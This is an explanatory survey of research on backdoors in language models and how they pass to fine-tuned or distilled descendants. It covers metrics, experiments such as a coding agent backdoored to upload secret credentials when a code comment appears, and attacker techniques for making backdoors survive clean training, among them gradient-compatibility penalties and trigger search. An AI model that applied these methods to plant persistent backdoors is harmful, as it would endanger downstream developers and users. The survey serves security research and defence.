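# How backdoors pass from a pretrained model to the models fine-tuned or distilled from it

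## Backdoors and the reuse of pretrained models

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. A trigger can be a rare word, a small patch in an image, a style of writing or a topic of conversation. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour it causes, called the target behaviour. On other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing gives them no reason to suspect a backdoor.

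A backdoor in one model can affect others because few developers train a large model from scratch. Most start from a base model, a pretrained model that somebody else has released, and train it further for their own purpose. Others train a new model to imitate an existing one. The result in both cases is a downstream model, and its developer usually cannot tell whether the original model's developer planted a backdoor. Sometimes the backdoor carries over to the downstream model, and sometimes the later training removes it. Researchers have been trying since 2017 to determine when each happens.

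### How a backdoor works and how researchers measure it

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains how a backdoor can exist by describing two neural networks side by side. One does the intended job, such as classifying images, and the other detects the trigger. A final layer outputs the first network's answer unless the second has detected the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's answer. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user expects a standard architecture, but one network can do both jobs if it has the right weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output. The attacker finds such weights by training on normal examples with correct labels, mixed with copies that contain the trigger and have the attacker's chosen label. Gu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The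 backdoored network's error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and it gave the attacker's label on more than 99.9% of images with the pixel.

Two rates describe a backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does the same. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write them as averages over inputs x:

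ASR(π) = E[ 1{π(x_δ) = a*} ]

FTR(π) = E[ 1{π(x) = a*} ]

Here π is the model, x_δ is the input x with the trigger δ inserted, and a* is the target behaviour. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the model does a* and 0 otherwise.

Zhan and colleagues tested a software-engineering agent, a language model that reads a code base and issues commands to change it. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the target behaviour was a command that uploads the project's file of secret credentials to the attacker's server. They gave the agent 100 inputs with the comment and the same 100 without it. After a developer's clean training, a model with 7 billion parameters issued the command on 20 of the triggered inputs and on none of the others, so its ASR was 20% and its FTR was 0%. With samples of this size, the true ASR could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, and the true FTR could be as high as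 roughly 3%.

Neither the ASR nor the FTR is very informative on its own. A model that uploaded credentials on every input would have an ASR of 100%, but its FTR would also be 100%, so its developer would notice within minutes. An attack with an ASR of 20% can still succeed if the attacker can place the trigger in many projects, because only some of the attempts need to work.

### How developers reuse a model

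Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses the word for any update of the parameters that adapts a model to a new task. A developer chooses separately which weights to change and what to train on.

In full fine-tuning, the developer updates all the base model's weights. The downstream model keeps the base model's shape, and each weight starts from a value that the base model's maker set. Full fine-tuning takes a great deal of memory and computing power for very large models.

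Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. The developer freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. Developers can share the trained matrices as a separate file, called an adapter, which other people attach to their own copy of the base model.

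In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects inputs together with the answers a good model would give. Training then raises the probability the model assigns to each token of those answers (a token is a word or a piece of one).

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so no example answers are needed. For a coding agent, the reward may depend on whether the finished code fixes the reported bug. Both SFT and RL can be done with full fine-tuning or LoRA. Researchers call fine-tuning benign when the developer does not know about the backdoor and trains on clean data.

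Unlike all of these, distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's answers, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible answers, often because the student is smaller and takes less compute to run. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, and when it doesn't, a backdoor in the teacher can reach it only through the teacher's outputs.

### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

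The development of Composer 2, a commercial coding model, involved several of these steps in sequence. Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, released it in March 2026. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's research team started with Kimi K2.5, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. The team chose it by comparing candidates on knowledge of code, prediction of Cursor's own code base, ability to track a program's state, and running efficiency. A backdoored model could do well on all of these measures, since none of them involves the trigger.

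Cursor then continued the model's pretraining on a mixture of mostly code, added a short phase of SFT, and finished with large-scale RL that updated all the parameters. To make the model answer faster, Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens ahead and used distillation to train them to match the probabilities of the model's own main output layer.

According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor left Kimi out of the launch announcement for Composer 2 and confirmed the connection after users spotted references to it. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. Cursor built the successor, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint,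 so at least two products are based on one set of released weights. For Composer 2.5, Cursor put 85% of the compute into additional training.

Such shares measure effort and are a poor guide to which behaviours survive training. Training changes a behaviour only as far as it alters the weights behind that behaviour, and a developer's clean coding tasks would not normally contain an attacker's trigger. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 as an example of building on third-party weights, but they do not suggest that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor.

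The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn in a joint report that a developer can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Cursor told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), now sells the product as Grok Build.

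### The threat model

A threat model sets out what the attacker and the defender can each do and know. For an inherited backdoor, the attacker controls the base model until its release, and may train it on anything or alter its weights by hand. The developer then controls all further training, including the data, the method, the number of steps and the tests. The attacker can act again only once the downstream model is in use, and must then get the trigger into its input. This can be easy with a coding agent, since the attacker may only need to put a comment into a public repository that the agent will read.

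Gu and colleagues give the attacker two goals in this setting. The downstream model must be accurate on the developer's validation data for the new task, or the developer will reject it. On inputs that contain the trigger, its output must also differ from that of the model the developer would have obtained from a clean base model.

The attacker's knowledge of the developer's plans differs between studies, and the results depend on it. Li and colleagues distinguish between knowledge of the later task and its data, of the training configuration, and of any defences. An attacker who must plan for every possible task faces a harder problem than one who knows the model will become a coding agent. Zhan and colleagues take a middle position, in which the attacker knows the task domain and the scaffold (the program that passes inputs to the model and executes its commands) but never sees the developer's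 training data. To enforce this, they divided 9,094 recorded agent sessions between the attacker and the developer so that no task appeared in both shares. Both shares still came from one collection and could include the same repositories, so the attacker's data probably resembled the developer's more closely than a real attacker could count on.

An inherited backdoor is easy to confuse with one that an attacker plants by poisoning the developer's own dataset, for example by contributing bad examples to a public collection that the developer uses for fine-tuning. In that attack, the developer's training puts the backdoor into the model. An inherited backdoor is already in the pretrained model and the developer's data are clean, so screening the data won't reveal it. The two are confused partly because attackers often use poisoned data to plant inherited backdoors too, but they do so in their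 own training run, before they release the model.

The other related threat is malicious code inside a model file. In February 2024, researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that ran hostile code on any machine that loaded them (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). An analyst can find this conventional malware by reading the code. A backdoor in the weights, however, needs no code of its own. It consists of numbers like all the others in the file, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour by inspecting its contents alone.

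### The first demonstration, on road signs

In 2017, Gu and colleagues used image classifiers that are tiny by present standards, but later studies have kept their form of the question. They trained a network to find US traffic signs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. One version of the network classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing the square as speed limits. To test this outside the dataset, the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. Another version gave signs with the trigger a random wrong label, and its accuracy on them was 1.3%.

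Then they simulated an unsuspecting user who downloads a backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The Swedish dataset has five classes and the American one has three, so the user enlarges the output layer. The user then retrains the network's last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images and leaves the earlier, convolutional layers unchanged. This was common practice at the time, because the early layers detect edges and shapes that are useful for many tasks. For comparison, the researchers adapted a US network without a backdoor in the same way.

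| Starting point of the Swedish network | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, strengthened 20-fold | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The yellow square lowers the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the backdoored network's by 13.3, so the backdoor accounts for about 11 points of the drop. Without the trigger, the backdoored network is the more accurate of the two, so a user choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

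The backdoor survived because the user's retraining did not change the layer that held it. In the US network, Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons fired in the Swedish network. This suggested that an attacker could strengthen the backdoor before release by multiplying the weights that feed these neurons. The last row of the table gives the result for a factor of 20. Accuracy on triggered images was 45.1%, against 70.2% for the honest network, and this gap is the 25% loss that the paper's abstract reports. The stronger attack also lowered accuracy on clean images to 4.4 points below the honest network, which a careful user might have noticed.

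Users in 2017 may not have checked pretrained models carefully. The most popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that had 39 models and that an attacker could have edited. One of the models did not match its published checksum, a short code that should change if anybody alters the file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, and none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the mismatch was an innocent oversight.

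The experiment has several limitations. The attacker could lower accuracy on Swedish signs but did not choose which wrong answer the network gave, so there is no ASR to compare with later work. The two tasks were also closely related. Most importantly, the user froze the layers that held the trigger detector, whereas a developer like Cursor updates every parameter. Recent experiments on language models test backdoors against more extensive training. In one, by Zhan and colleagues, 3,000 steps of benign SFT cut the ASR of the 7-billion-parameter coding agent from 100% to 20%, and RL afterwards left it at 20%. When the attacker had prepared the backdoor before release to withstand such training, the ASR was 74% after SFT and 76% after RL.

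## What counts as an inherited backdoor

A downstream model has inherited a backdoor if it shows the target behaviour when the trigger is present, does not show it otherwise, and would not have shown it if the base model or teacher had been clean. The comparison with a clean starting point makes inheritance a claim about causes. Let M be the downstream model, and let M₀ be the model that the same developer would have obtained, with the same data and training, from a clean base model or teacher. The inherited part of the behaviour is then

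[ASR(M) − FTR(M)] − [ASR(M₀) − FTR(M₀)]

In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call the difference ASR − FTR the Conditional Gap. They measure it on pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they contain the trigger. Subtracting the gap for M₀ removes any effect the trigger has on a clean model. Gu and colleagues' road-sign experiment allows a similar subtraction because they also adapted a clean US network.

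A trigger can change the output of a clean model too. An article that names a politician is more likely to be about politics, so a good topic classifier should take the name into account. Even meaningless patterns can have an effect. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes small image patches that consistently make models trained on clean data misclassify pictures. An experimenter who tested only the backdoored model could mistake such a natural weakness for an inherited backdoor.

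### Why a high ASR is not enough

Some distillation results show how misleading the attack success rate (ASR) can be. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in teacher models and distilled students from them on a clean public dataset. In one set of experiments, the target behaviour was complying with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse; in another, it was answering in French.

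| Teacher and student | Target behaviour | Student's ASR | Student's FTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Comply with harmful request | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Comply with harmful request | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Comply with harmful request | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Answer in French | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Answer in French | 62.8% | 1.9% |
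| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Answer in French | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The Qwen student in the first row has the highest ASR of the three that learned from teachers with the harmful target, but it also complies with 45.3% of harmful requests that contain no trigger, compared with 4.3% for its teacher. It has lost much of its safety training, so an attacker hardly needs the trigger. For the Mistral student in the third row, the trigger makes no measurable difference.

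Distillation can weaken refusals even when the teacher is clean. In the main experiments, which used Llama 3 models, students of a clean teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests, or about 20% when the distillation data were mathematics problems. An attack success rate of 20% could therefore come entirely from the distillation. The French results are much better evidence of inheritance, because students of a clean teacher answered in French about 0% of the time.

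### Selectivity and the student without a teacher

The ASR and FTR compare inputs that contain the trigger with ordinary inputs, so a model that reacts to anything strange can score the same as one that reacts only to the trigger. Work on image classifiers had already shown that poisoning is imprecise. Sun and Agarwal (2020) did not know the original trigger but constructed alternatives that worked on poisoned classifiers, in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that a poisoned network's ordinary mistakes also tend towards the attacker's label.

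Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, studied what happens to this imprecision when the teacher is a language model. The trigger was a rare two-letter string, and the target behaviour was a fixed refusal sentence. They used three model families. The teacher and student had 3 and 0.5 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 3 and 1 billion in Llama 3.2, and 4 and 1 billion in Gemma 3. They planted the trigger at a random place between words in half of the teachers and at the end of the instruction in the other half. They made three teachers of each kind, varying the random choices in training.

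Each student learned from its teacher's answers to 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, and from the teacher's next-token probabilities. The researchers then gave every model the same 120 new instructions in eight versions. One version was unchanged, one contained the trigger, and six contained other two-letter strings as controls. Each model answered every version of each instruction eight times, for a total of 7,680 answers per model.

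Selectivity is the firing rate on the trigger minus the mean firing rate on the control strings, where a model fires if its answer begins with the exact refusal:

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅ + C₆) / 6

A is the rate for the trigger and each C is the rate for one control string. For the Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger, S = 0.963 − 0.514, or about 0.45. For their students, S = 0.161 − 0.186, or about −0.03. The students refused 12.0% of the unchanged instructions, so their Conditional Gap is about 4 percentage points. This gap is not evidence of weak inheritance, because the control strings raised the refusal rate slightly more than the trigger did.

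The table gives the averages for all three families. The last column is for students trained on the same prompts without a teacher. The researchers gave these students human-written answers to the 2,850 clean prompts and supplied the refusal themselves for the 150 triggered ones.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher fires on trigger / controls | Teacher's S | Student fires on trigger / controls | Student's S | S without a teacher |
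|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3% / 51.4% | 0.450 | 16.1% / 18.6% | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5% / 99.0% | 0.005 | 95.0% / 43.7% | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% / 38.3% | 0.612 | 47.4% / 28.4% | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama, end | 100% / 70.6% | 0.294 | 96.9% / 5.8% | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% / 14.1% | 0.858 | 79.2% / 25.5% | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% / 13.1% | 0.866 | 97.4% / 16.9% | 0.805 | 0.771 |

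With a randomly placed trigger, all nine students were less selective than their teachers. The Qwen students were less selective because the backdoor did not transfer to them. The Gemma students still fired on most triggered inputs, but they also fired on the wrong strings more often than their teachers did. With the trigger at the end, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers.

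Some Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The three Llama teachers with the trigger at the end had selectivities of 0.09, 0.19 and 0.61, yet all their students had selectivities of about 0.91. Students trained without a teacher reached 0.886 and fired on 91% to 93% of triggered inputs. The 150 poisoned examples were enough to teach both the backdoor and when it should fire, so the teacher's selectivity mattered little.

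A clean teacher would presumably have answered the 150 triggered prompts normally, so a Llama student distilled from it would have had no refusals to copy. The students without a teacher got those refusals from the researchers, who played an attacker able to write both prompts and answers, which is ordinary data poisoning. The distilled students got the refusals from the backdoored teacher, so by the definition above the backdoor was probably inherited, even though it took only 150 short answers to pass it on. Distilling students from clean teachers would have settled the question, but Sumit and colleagues did not do this.

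The Qwen students, the smallest of all, did need a teacher to learn the trigger at the end. Those given the teacher's written answers but not its probabilities reached a selectivity of 0.398, about three quarters of the way from no teacher to full distillation. Their training data contained the same 150 refusals as that of the students without a teacher and differed only in the answers to the clean prompts. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small student can imitate a related model's prose more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity for the few poisoned examples. If so, a clean model's prose might help just as much, and part of the teacher's contribution would be unrelated to its backdoor.

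### Imprecise triggers and triggers that depend on position

The Qwen teachers with the trigger at the end are a difficult case for any definition. Their backdoor fired on 99.5% of inputs with the trigger and 0.3% of unchanged inputs, so their Conditional Gap is nearly perfect. Their selectivity is almost zero, because they refused whenever an instruction ended in any of the two-letter strings. An attacker could still use this backdoor, and an ordinary user would rarely set it off by accident. It therefore makes sense to use ordinary inputs to decide whether a backdoor has passed to a student, and control strings to decide whether the student's backdoor is the same as the teacher's, broader, or narrower.

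Selectivity also depends on the choice of controls. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a classifier whose trigger was a reference to a particular RFC, a type of numbered internet standard. The backdoor fired on a reference to any RFC, but not on references of the same form to ISO or NIST standards. It would therefore look perfectly selective if tested against ISO references, but not at all selective if tested against other RFCs.

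Sumit and colleagues had a similar problem when they replaced the two-letter string with a sentence about regulation at the end of the instruction. The Qwen teachers' selectivity was only 0.17 against control sentences about other outside circumstances, such as the weather, but 0.93 against sentences about the reply, such as a request to be concise. Distillation lowered the second figure to 0.69 because the students often refused after a request about the reply too. The average of all six controls doesn't show the difference between the two kinds of control.

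A few inputs can also set off a backdoor very often even when the average false alarm rate is low. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a particular person's voice and the target model transcribes speech. False alarms were rare for randomly chosen speakers but more common for some similar voices. In the largest model tested, all 22 false alarms from speakers with the trigger speaker's accent came from two people, whom a test on random voices could easily have missed.

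Whether a backdoor fires also depends on the trigger's position. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end also fired when it appeared inside the instruction, on 44%, 84% and 89% of inputs. Their students fired on only 10% to 14% of such inputs, but on about 85% to 88% when the trigger was at the end. Students trained without a teacher had the same restriction. The students had learned the position from their own training data, in which the trigger always came last. An auditor who put the trigger inside the instruction, where it worked on the teacher, might wrongly declare the student clean.

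These results come from one rare string, one refusal and fairly small models. The six control strings did not include close variants of the trigger, such as the same string in capital letters, so the scores may overstate how precise even the most selective students were.

### Side effects on unrelated tasks

A backdoor can disturb a downstream task that the attacker did not design it for. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, call these disturbances backdoor complications. They studied four small language models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5), using five text-classification datasets to measure the complications and 11 more to test a way of reducing them.

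In the main experiment, the researchers trained each model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the poisoned reviews, they replaced the first word with a politician's surname and always used the label the attacker had chosen. They then removed the final classification layer, as an attacker might before publishing the rest as a base model. Acting as a user unaware of the backdoor, they added a new final layer for another task and trained only that layer on clean data. Finally, they compared the labels the new classifier gave to test inputs with and without the surname.

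Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of labels:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

P(x) is the share of triggered inputs that receive label x, and Q(x) is the share of clean inputs that do. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. One BERT-based classifier sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories. It labelled 6.09% of clean entries as animals, but 99.88% of the same entries once the surname replaced their first word. This label contributes 0.9988 × ln(0.9988 / 0.0609), or about 2.79, which is nearly all of the divergence. Other combinations of model and task changed much less. For example, a spam detector built on BART had a divergence of 0.0015 when the attacker's label was "positive".

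Such side effects can expose the attacker. An attacker who wants to influence opinion may choose a famous name or brand as the trigger because it occurs often. A developer whose classifier then labels every text containing that name as an animal has good reason to suspect the base model. However, the attacker can reduce these side effects by training the backdoor together with several other tasks, in which texts containing the trigger keep their correct labels. When Zhang and colleagues did this with four extra tasks, most divergences on ten new tasks fell below 0.1, while the ASR on film reviews stayed above 99%. A developer who sees no side effects therefore cannot conclude that the base model is clean.

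By the definition above, a complication is not an inherited backdoor, because the attacker's target label, "negative", does not exist in the new task and the attacker did not choose "animal". The complication does show that the base model's reaction to the trigger has survived, which an attack success rate (ASR) for the original target would miss. The ASR would also miss this reaction if later training made the trigger cause a different action.

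Zhang and colleagues compared inputs with and without the trigger in the same classifier. They did not subtract the effect of the surname on a classifier built from a clean base model. A politician's name might push some entries towards "office holder" even without a backdoor. This effect can hardly explain why nearly every entry was classified as an animal, but the smaller divergences are harder to interpret. The user in the experiment also left the base model's weights unchanged, which gives a backdoor the best chance of surviving.

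### The comparisons that a transfer experiment needs

A sound experiment must compare two base models or teachers that differ only in the backdoor, using the same downstream training for both. In distillation, the clean teacher must answer the same prompts as the backdoored one, including any that contain the trigger.

Fu and colleagues came close to this comparison by altering the teacher's signal. In their distillation method, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. For each prompt, they averaged the teacher's log-probabilities with and without the trigger, and trained the student on that average in both cases. This removed the difference made by the trigger but kept the rest of the signal. The student's Conditional Gap fell to nearly zero in all four teacher–student pairs. When they kept the size of the difference but swapped its direction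 in half of the input pairs, the Conditional Gap shrank and sometimes reversed. The student had evidently learned from a difference consistently tied to the trigger. A clean teacher is still the better control, because the averaged signal may contain some of the target behaviour.

The experimenter should test the original model and both downstream models on the same inputs with the trigger, without it, and with control strings in its place. The controls should include strings that closely resemble the trigger, and the results should list each control separately. The trigger should also appear in more than one position. If the downstream data contain triggered examples, training a student on them without a teacher shows whether those examples are enough to create the backdoor.

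All of this needs several training runs. Sumit and colleagues trained three Llama teachers with a randomly placed trigger. The teachers differed only in the random choices made during training, yet their selectivities were 0.29, 0.87 and 0.68. With a single teacher, the researchers might have reported that distillation reduced selectivity by 0.13, or by 0.75, depending on which teacher they had.

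## What ordinary fine-tuning does to a backdoor

Benign fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor, even though the developer's data never contain the trigger, because the model uses the same weights for inputs with and without it. When a coding agent reads a file containing the attacker's comment, almost all of the text is ordinary code. Training on clean sessions adjusts the weights to make normal commands more likely. Part of that adjustment carries over to the file with the comment, making the attacker's command less likely there.

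How much fine-tuning weakens the backdoor depends on the backdoor itself, the developer's data and the amount of training. A short calculation for a single training step shows why.

### The effect of one training step

A training loss is a number that falls as the model's predictions improve. The clean loss L_cl measures how poorly the model predicts the answers in the developer's data. The backdoor loss L_bd measures how poorly it predicts the target behaviour a* on triggered inputs x_δ:

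L_bd(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a* | x_δ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and π_θ(a* | x_δ) is the probability the model gives to the target behaviour. A loss of zero means the model is certain to show that behaviour. The developer never calculates L_bd, but changing the weights can change it.

The gradient of a loss lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Call the gradients of the two losses G_cl and G_bd. In one training step, the developer moves the weights a small distance against the clean gradient:

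θ′ = θ − η G_cl

The learning rate η sets the distance. For a small enough step, the backdoor loss changes by roughly the slope for each weight times the change in that weight, summed over all the weights. Since the change is −η G_cl,

L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_cl)

The inner product G_bd · G_cl multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. When it is negative, a step that lowers the clean-task loss raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. When it is positive, the same step strengthens the backdoor without the developer knowing.

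Suppose L_bd starts at 0.10, so the target probability is e^−0.10, or about 0.90. The developer takes 1,000 steps with η = 0.001. If the inner product is −2 at every step, each step adds 0.002 to the loss, so the loss reaches 2.10 and the probability falls to about 0.12. If the inner product is −0.5, the loss reaches 0.60 and the probability falls to about 0.55.

The ASR can exaggerate this difference. Zhan and colleagues had their coding agents always output the likeliest next token. A target with a probability of 0.55 then always appears, because each of its tokens is likelier than any alternative. A target with a probability of 0.12 can easily be replaced by a normal answer. As the backdoor weakens, the ASR on similar inputs may therefore stay high and then drop quickly.

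### Initial strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues take two factors from this formula. They measure the backdoor's strength before the developer's training as

S = −log( L_bd + ε )

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. They measure its gradient compatibility with the clean data as

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

Dividing the dot product of the two gradients by ‖G_bd‖, the length of the backdoor gradient, gives C, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. If C is positive, the next training step on clean data should strengthen the backdoor.

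The formula alone does not explain why a backdoor's initial strength matters much. In the 7-billion-parameter (7B) agent, the ordinary backdoor had a strength of 10.9 and a loss of about 0.00002, while a strengthened version had a strength of 14.3 and a loss below 0.000001. If every clean step added the same amount to the loss, such a small difference in starting loss would not matter.

More likely, a strong backdoor erodes slowly at first. When a model is almost certain of an output, its loss is nearly flat, so G_bd is tiny and a clean step barely changes L_bd. The slope steepens as the probability falls. In this range it is roughly proportional to the loss, so each step multiplies the loss instead of adding a fixed amount. If the loss grew by 1% per step, the stronger backdoor would take about 340 more steps than the weaker one to reach the same loss. This is also a good reason to measure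 strength on a logarithmic scale.

The first-order formula is therefore unreliable over long training. If the inner product stayed at +2, the formula would give the example above a final loss of −1.90, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The clean gradient also changes direction from one batch to the next and shrinks as the model learns the examples. Common training algorithms rescale the gradient separately for each weight, which can reverse a step's effect on the backdoor. So Zhan and colleagues treat S and C as properties of the released model that may predict the backdoor's survival, and test whether they do.

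### The coding agents after SFT and RL

Zhan and colleagues planted the credential-stealing backdoor in coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 30B) by training each model on 2,345 pairs of recorded sessions. One session in each pair contained the comment and ended with the upload command, while the other had no comment and ended with a normal command. All three models then had an ASR of 100%.

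The developer's SFT ran for 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean sessions, nearly five passes through the data. It reduced the ASR to 8% for the 3B model, 20% for the 7B and 7% for the 30B. The models then went through RL on 1,600 programming tasks, with full reward for fixing the bug and partial reward for a patch resembling the correct one. After RL, the ASRs were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each one-point change is a single answer out of 100 test inputs, which is too small to be meaningful.

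None of the models uploaded the credentials on any of the 100 inputs that lacked the comment. The target command contains the address of the attacker's server, which a clean model would be very unlikely to produce. Even an ASR of 7% is therefore good evidence of inheritance here, although Zhan and colleagues did not train a clean model the same way for comparison.

RL may have left the backdoor intact because it changed the weights so little. Its learning rate was a hundredth of SFT's, and it ran for 150 updates instead of 3,000. The results may therefore be weak evidence about large-scale RL of the kind Cursor used for Composer 2.

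In some tests the ASR rose during RL. When the comment appeared at the earliest possible point in the session, the 30B model's ASR went from 6% to 12%, but six more successes out of 100 in one training run is weak evidence of an increase. In an earlier experiment that divided the data differently, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51% to 70% under the same kind of test. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that rise, but Zhan and colleagues have not established its cause or whether it would recur in another run.

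More SFT weakened the 7B backdoor further, and new data weakened it much more than repeated data did. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 sessions lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. In two separate runs from roughly that point, the ASR stayed at 16% through 800 more updates on the old sessions but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new ones.

New data may erode a backdoor more because the model has not yet learned that data, so the clean gradient is larger. The comparison does not prove this, because the run on new data was also almost four times as long and used sessions in which an agent had failed to fix the bug. Training on failures might also make the agent worse at its job, but the researchers did not measure this.

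### Preparing a backdoor for later training

An attacker who expects the developer to fine-tune the model can try to make the inner product positive before release. This idea dates from the period when developers mainly fine-tuned small language models to classify text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, derived the same first-order formula and built an attack called RIPPLe from it. Ideally, the attacker would choose weights that give the lowest backdoor loss after the developer's whole training run, but this would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another. RIPPLe instead minimises

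L_bd(θ) + λ max( 0, −G_bd · G_cl )

The second term penalises a negative inner product and is zero otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An attacker without the developer's data calculates G_cl on a public dataset for a similar task.

Kurita and colleagues combined this penalty with a change to the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Fine-tuning barely alters the vector of a rare trigger word, because the word almost never occurs in the data. They therefore replaced the trigger's vector with the average vector of ten words strongly associated with the target label, such as "great" if the label is "positive".

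They tested the attack on BERT, an early language model, which the developer fine-tuned to classify film reviews. At the developer's usual settings, ordinary poisoning already gave an ASR of 100% in most cases. The exception was when the attacker used reviews from the film site IMDb. Ordinary poisoning then gave 14.5%, and the penalty raised this to 99.8%. The table gives the ASR when the developer used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, where the methods differed more. A clean model gave the target label on 6.3% of the triggered reviews.

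| Attacker's data | Poisoning only | With gradient penalty | With replaced vectors | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own film reviews | 39.5% | 50.5% | 50.7% | 63.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | 10.3% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 52.8% |
| Yelp business reviews | 25.5% | 14.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| Amazon product reviews | 14.7% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 55.8% |

The penalty alone raised the attack success rate (ASR) only when the attacker's data were also film reviews. With Yelp or Amazon data it lowered the ASR, perhaps because the attacker's clean gradient poorly approximated the developer's. Replacing the word vectors raised the ASR in every case. In a spam filter, the penalty alone left an ASR of 0.4%, the same as for a clean model, but adding the word-vector replacement raised it to 57.8%. Gradient compatibility was therefore only part of why these backdoors survived.

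#### Choosing a trigger that fits the clean task

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, applied the same principle to more recent language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, P-Trojan, searches for a trigger whose backdoor gradient points in a similar direction to the clean gradient. The attacker then uses that trigger to plant the backdoor by ordinary poisoning. To keep the search manageable, the method calculates the gradients with respect to the last layer's outputs, which contain far fewer numbers than the model's weights.

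In the main experiment, the model classified film reviews, and the backdoor's target behaviour was a fixed refusal. The developer first fine-tuned the model on clean reviews and then on programming and mathematics problems, with some of the reviews mixed in. Cui and colleagues compared P-Trojan with two alternatives, a trigger made of rare tokens and a trigger optimised only to produce the refusal.

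| Model and trigger | ASR at release | After clean reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, optimised for the refusal | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
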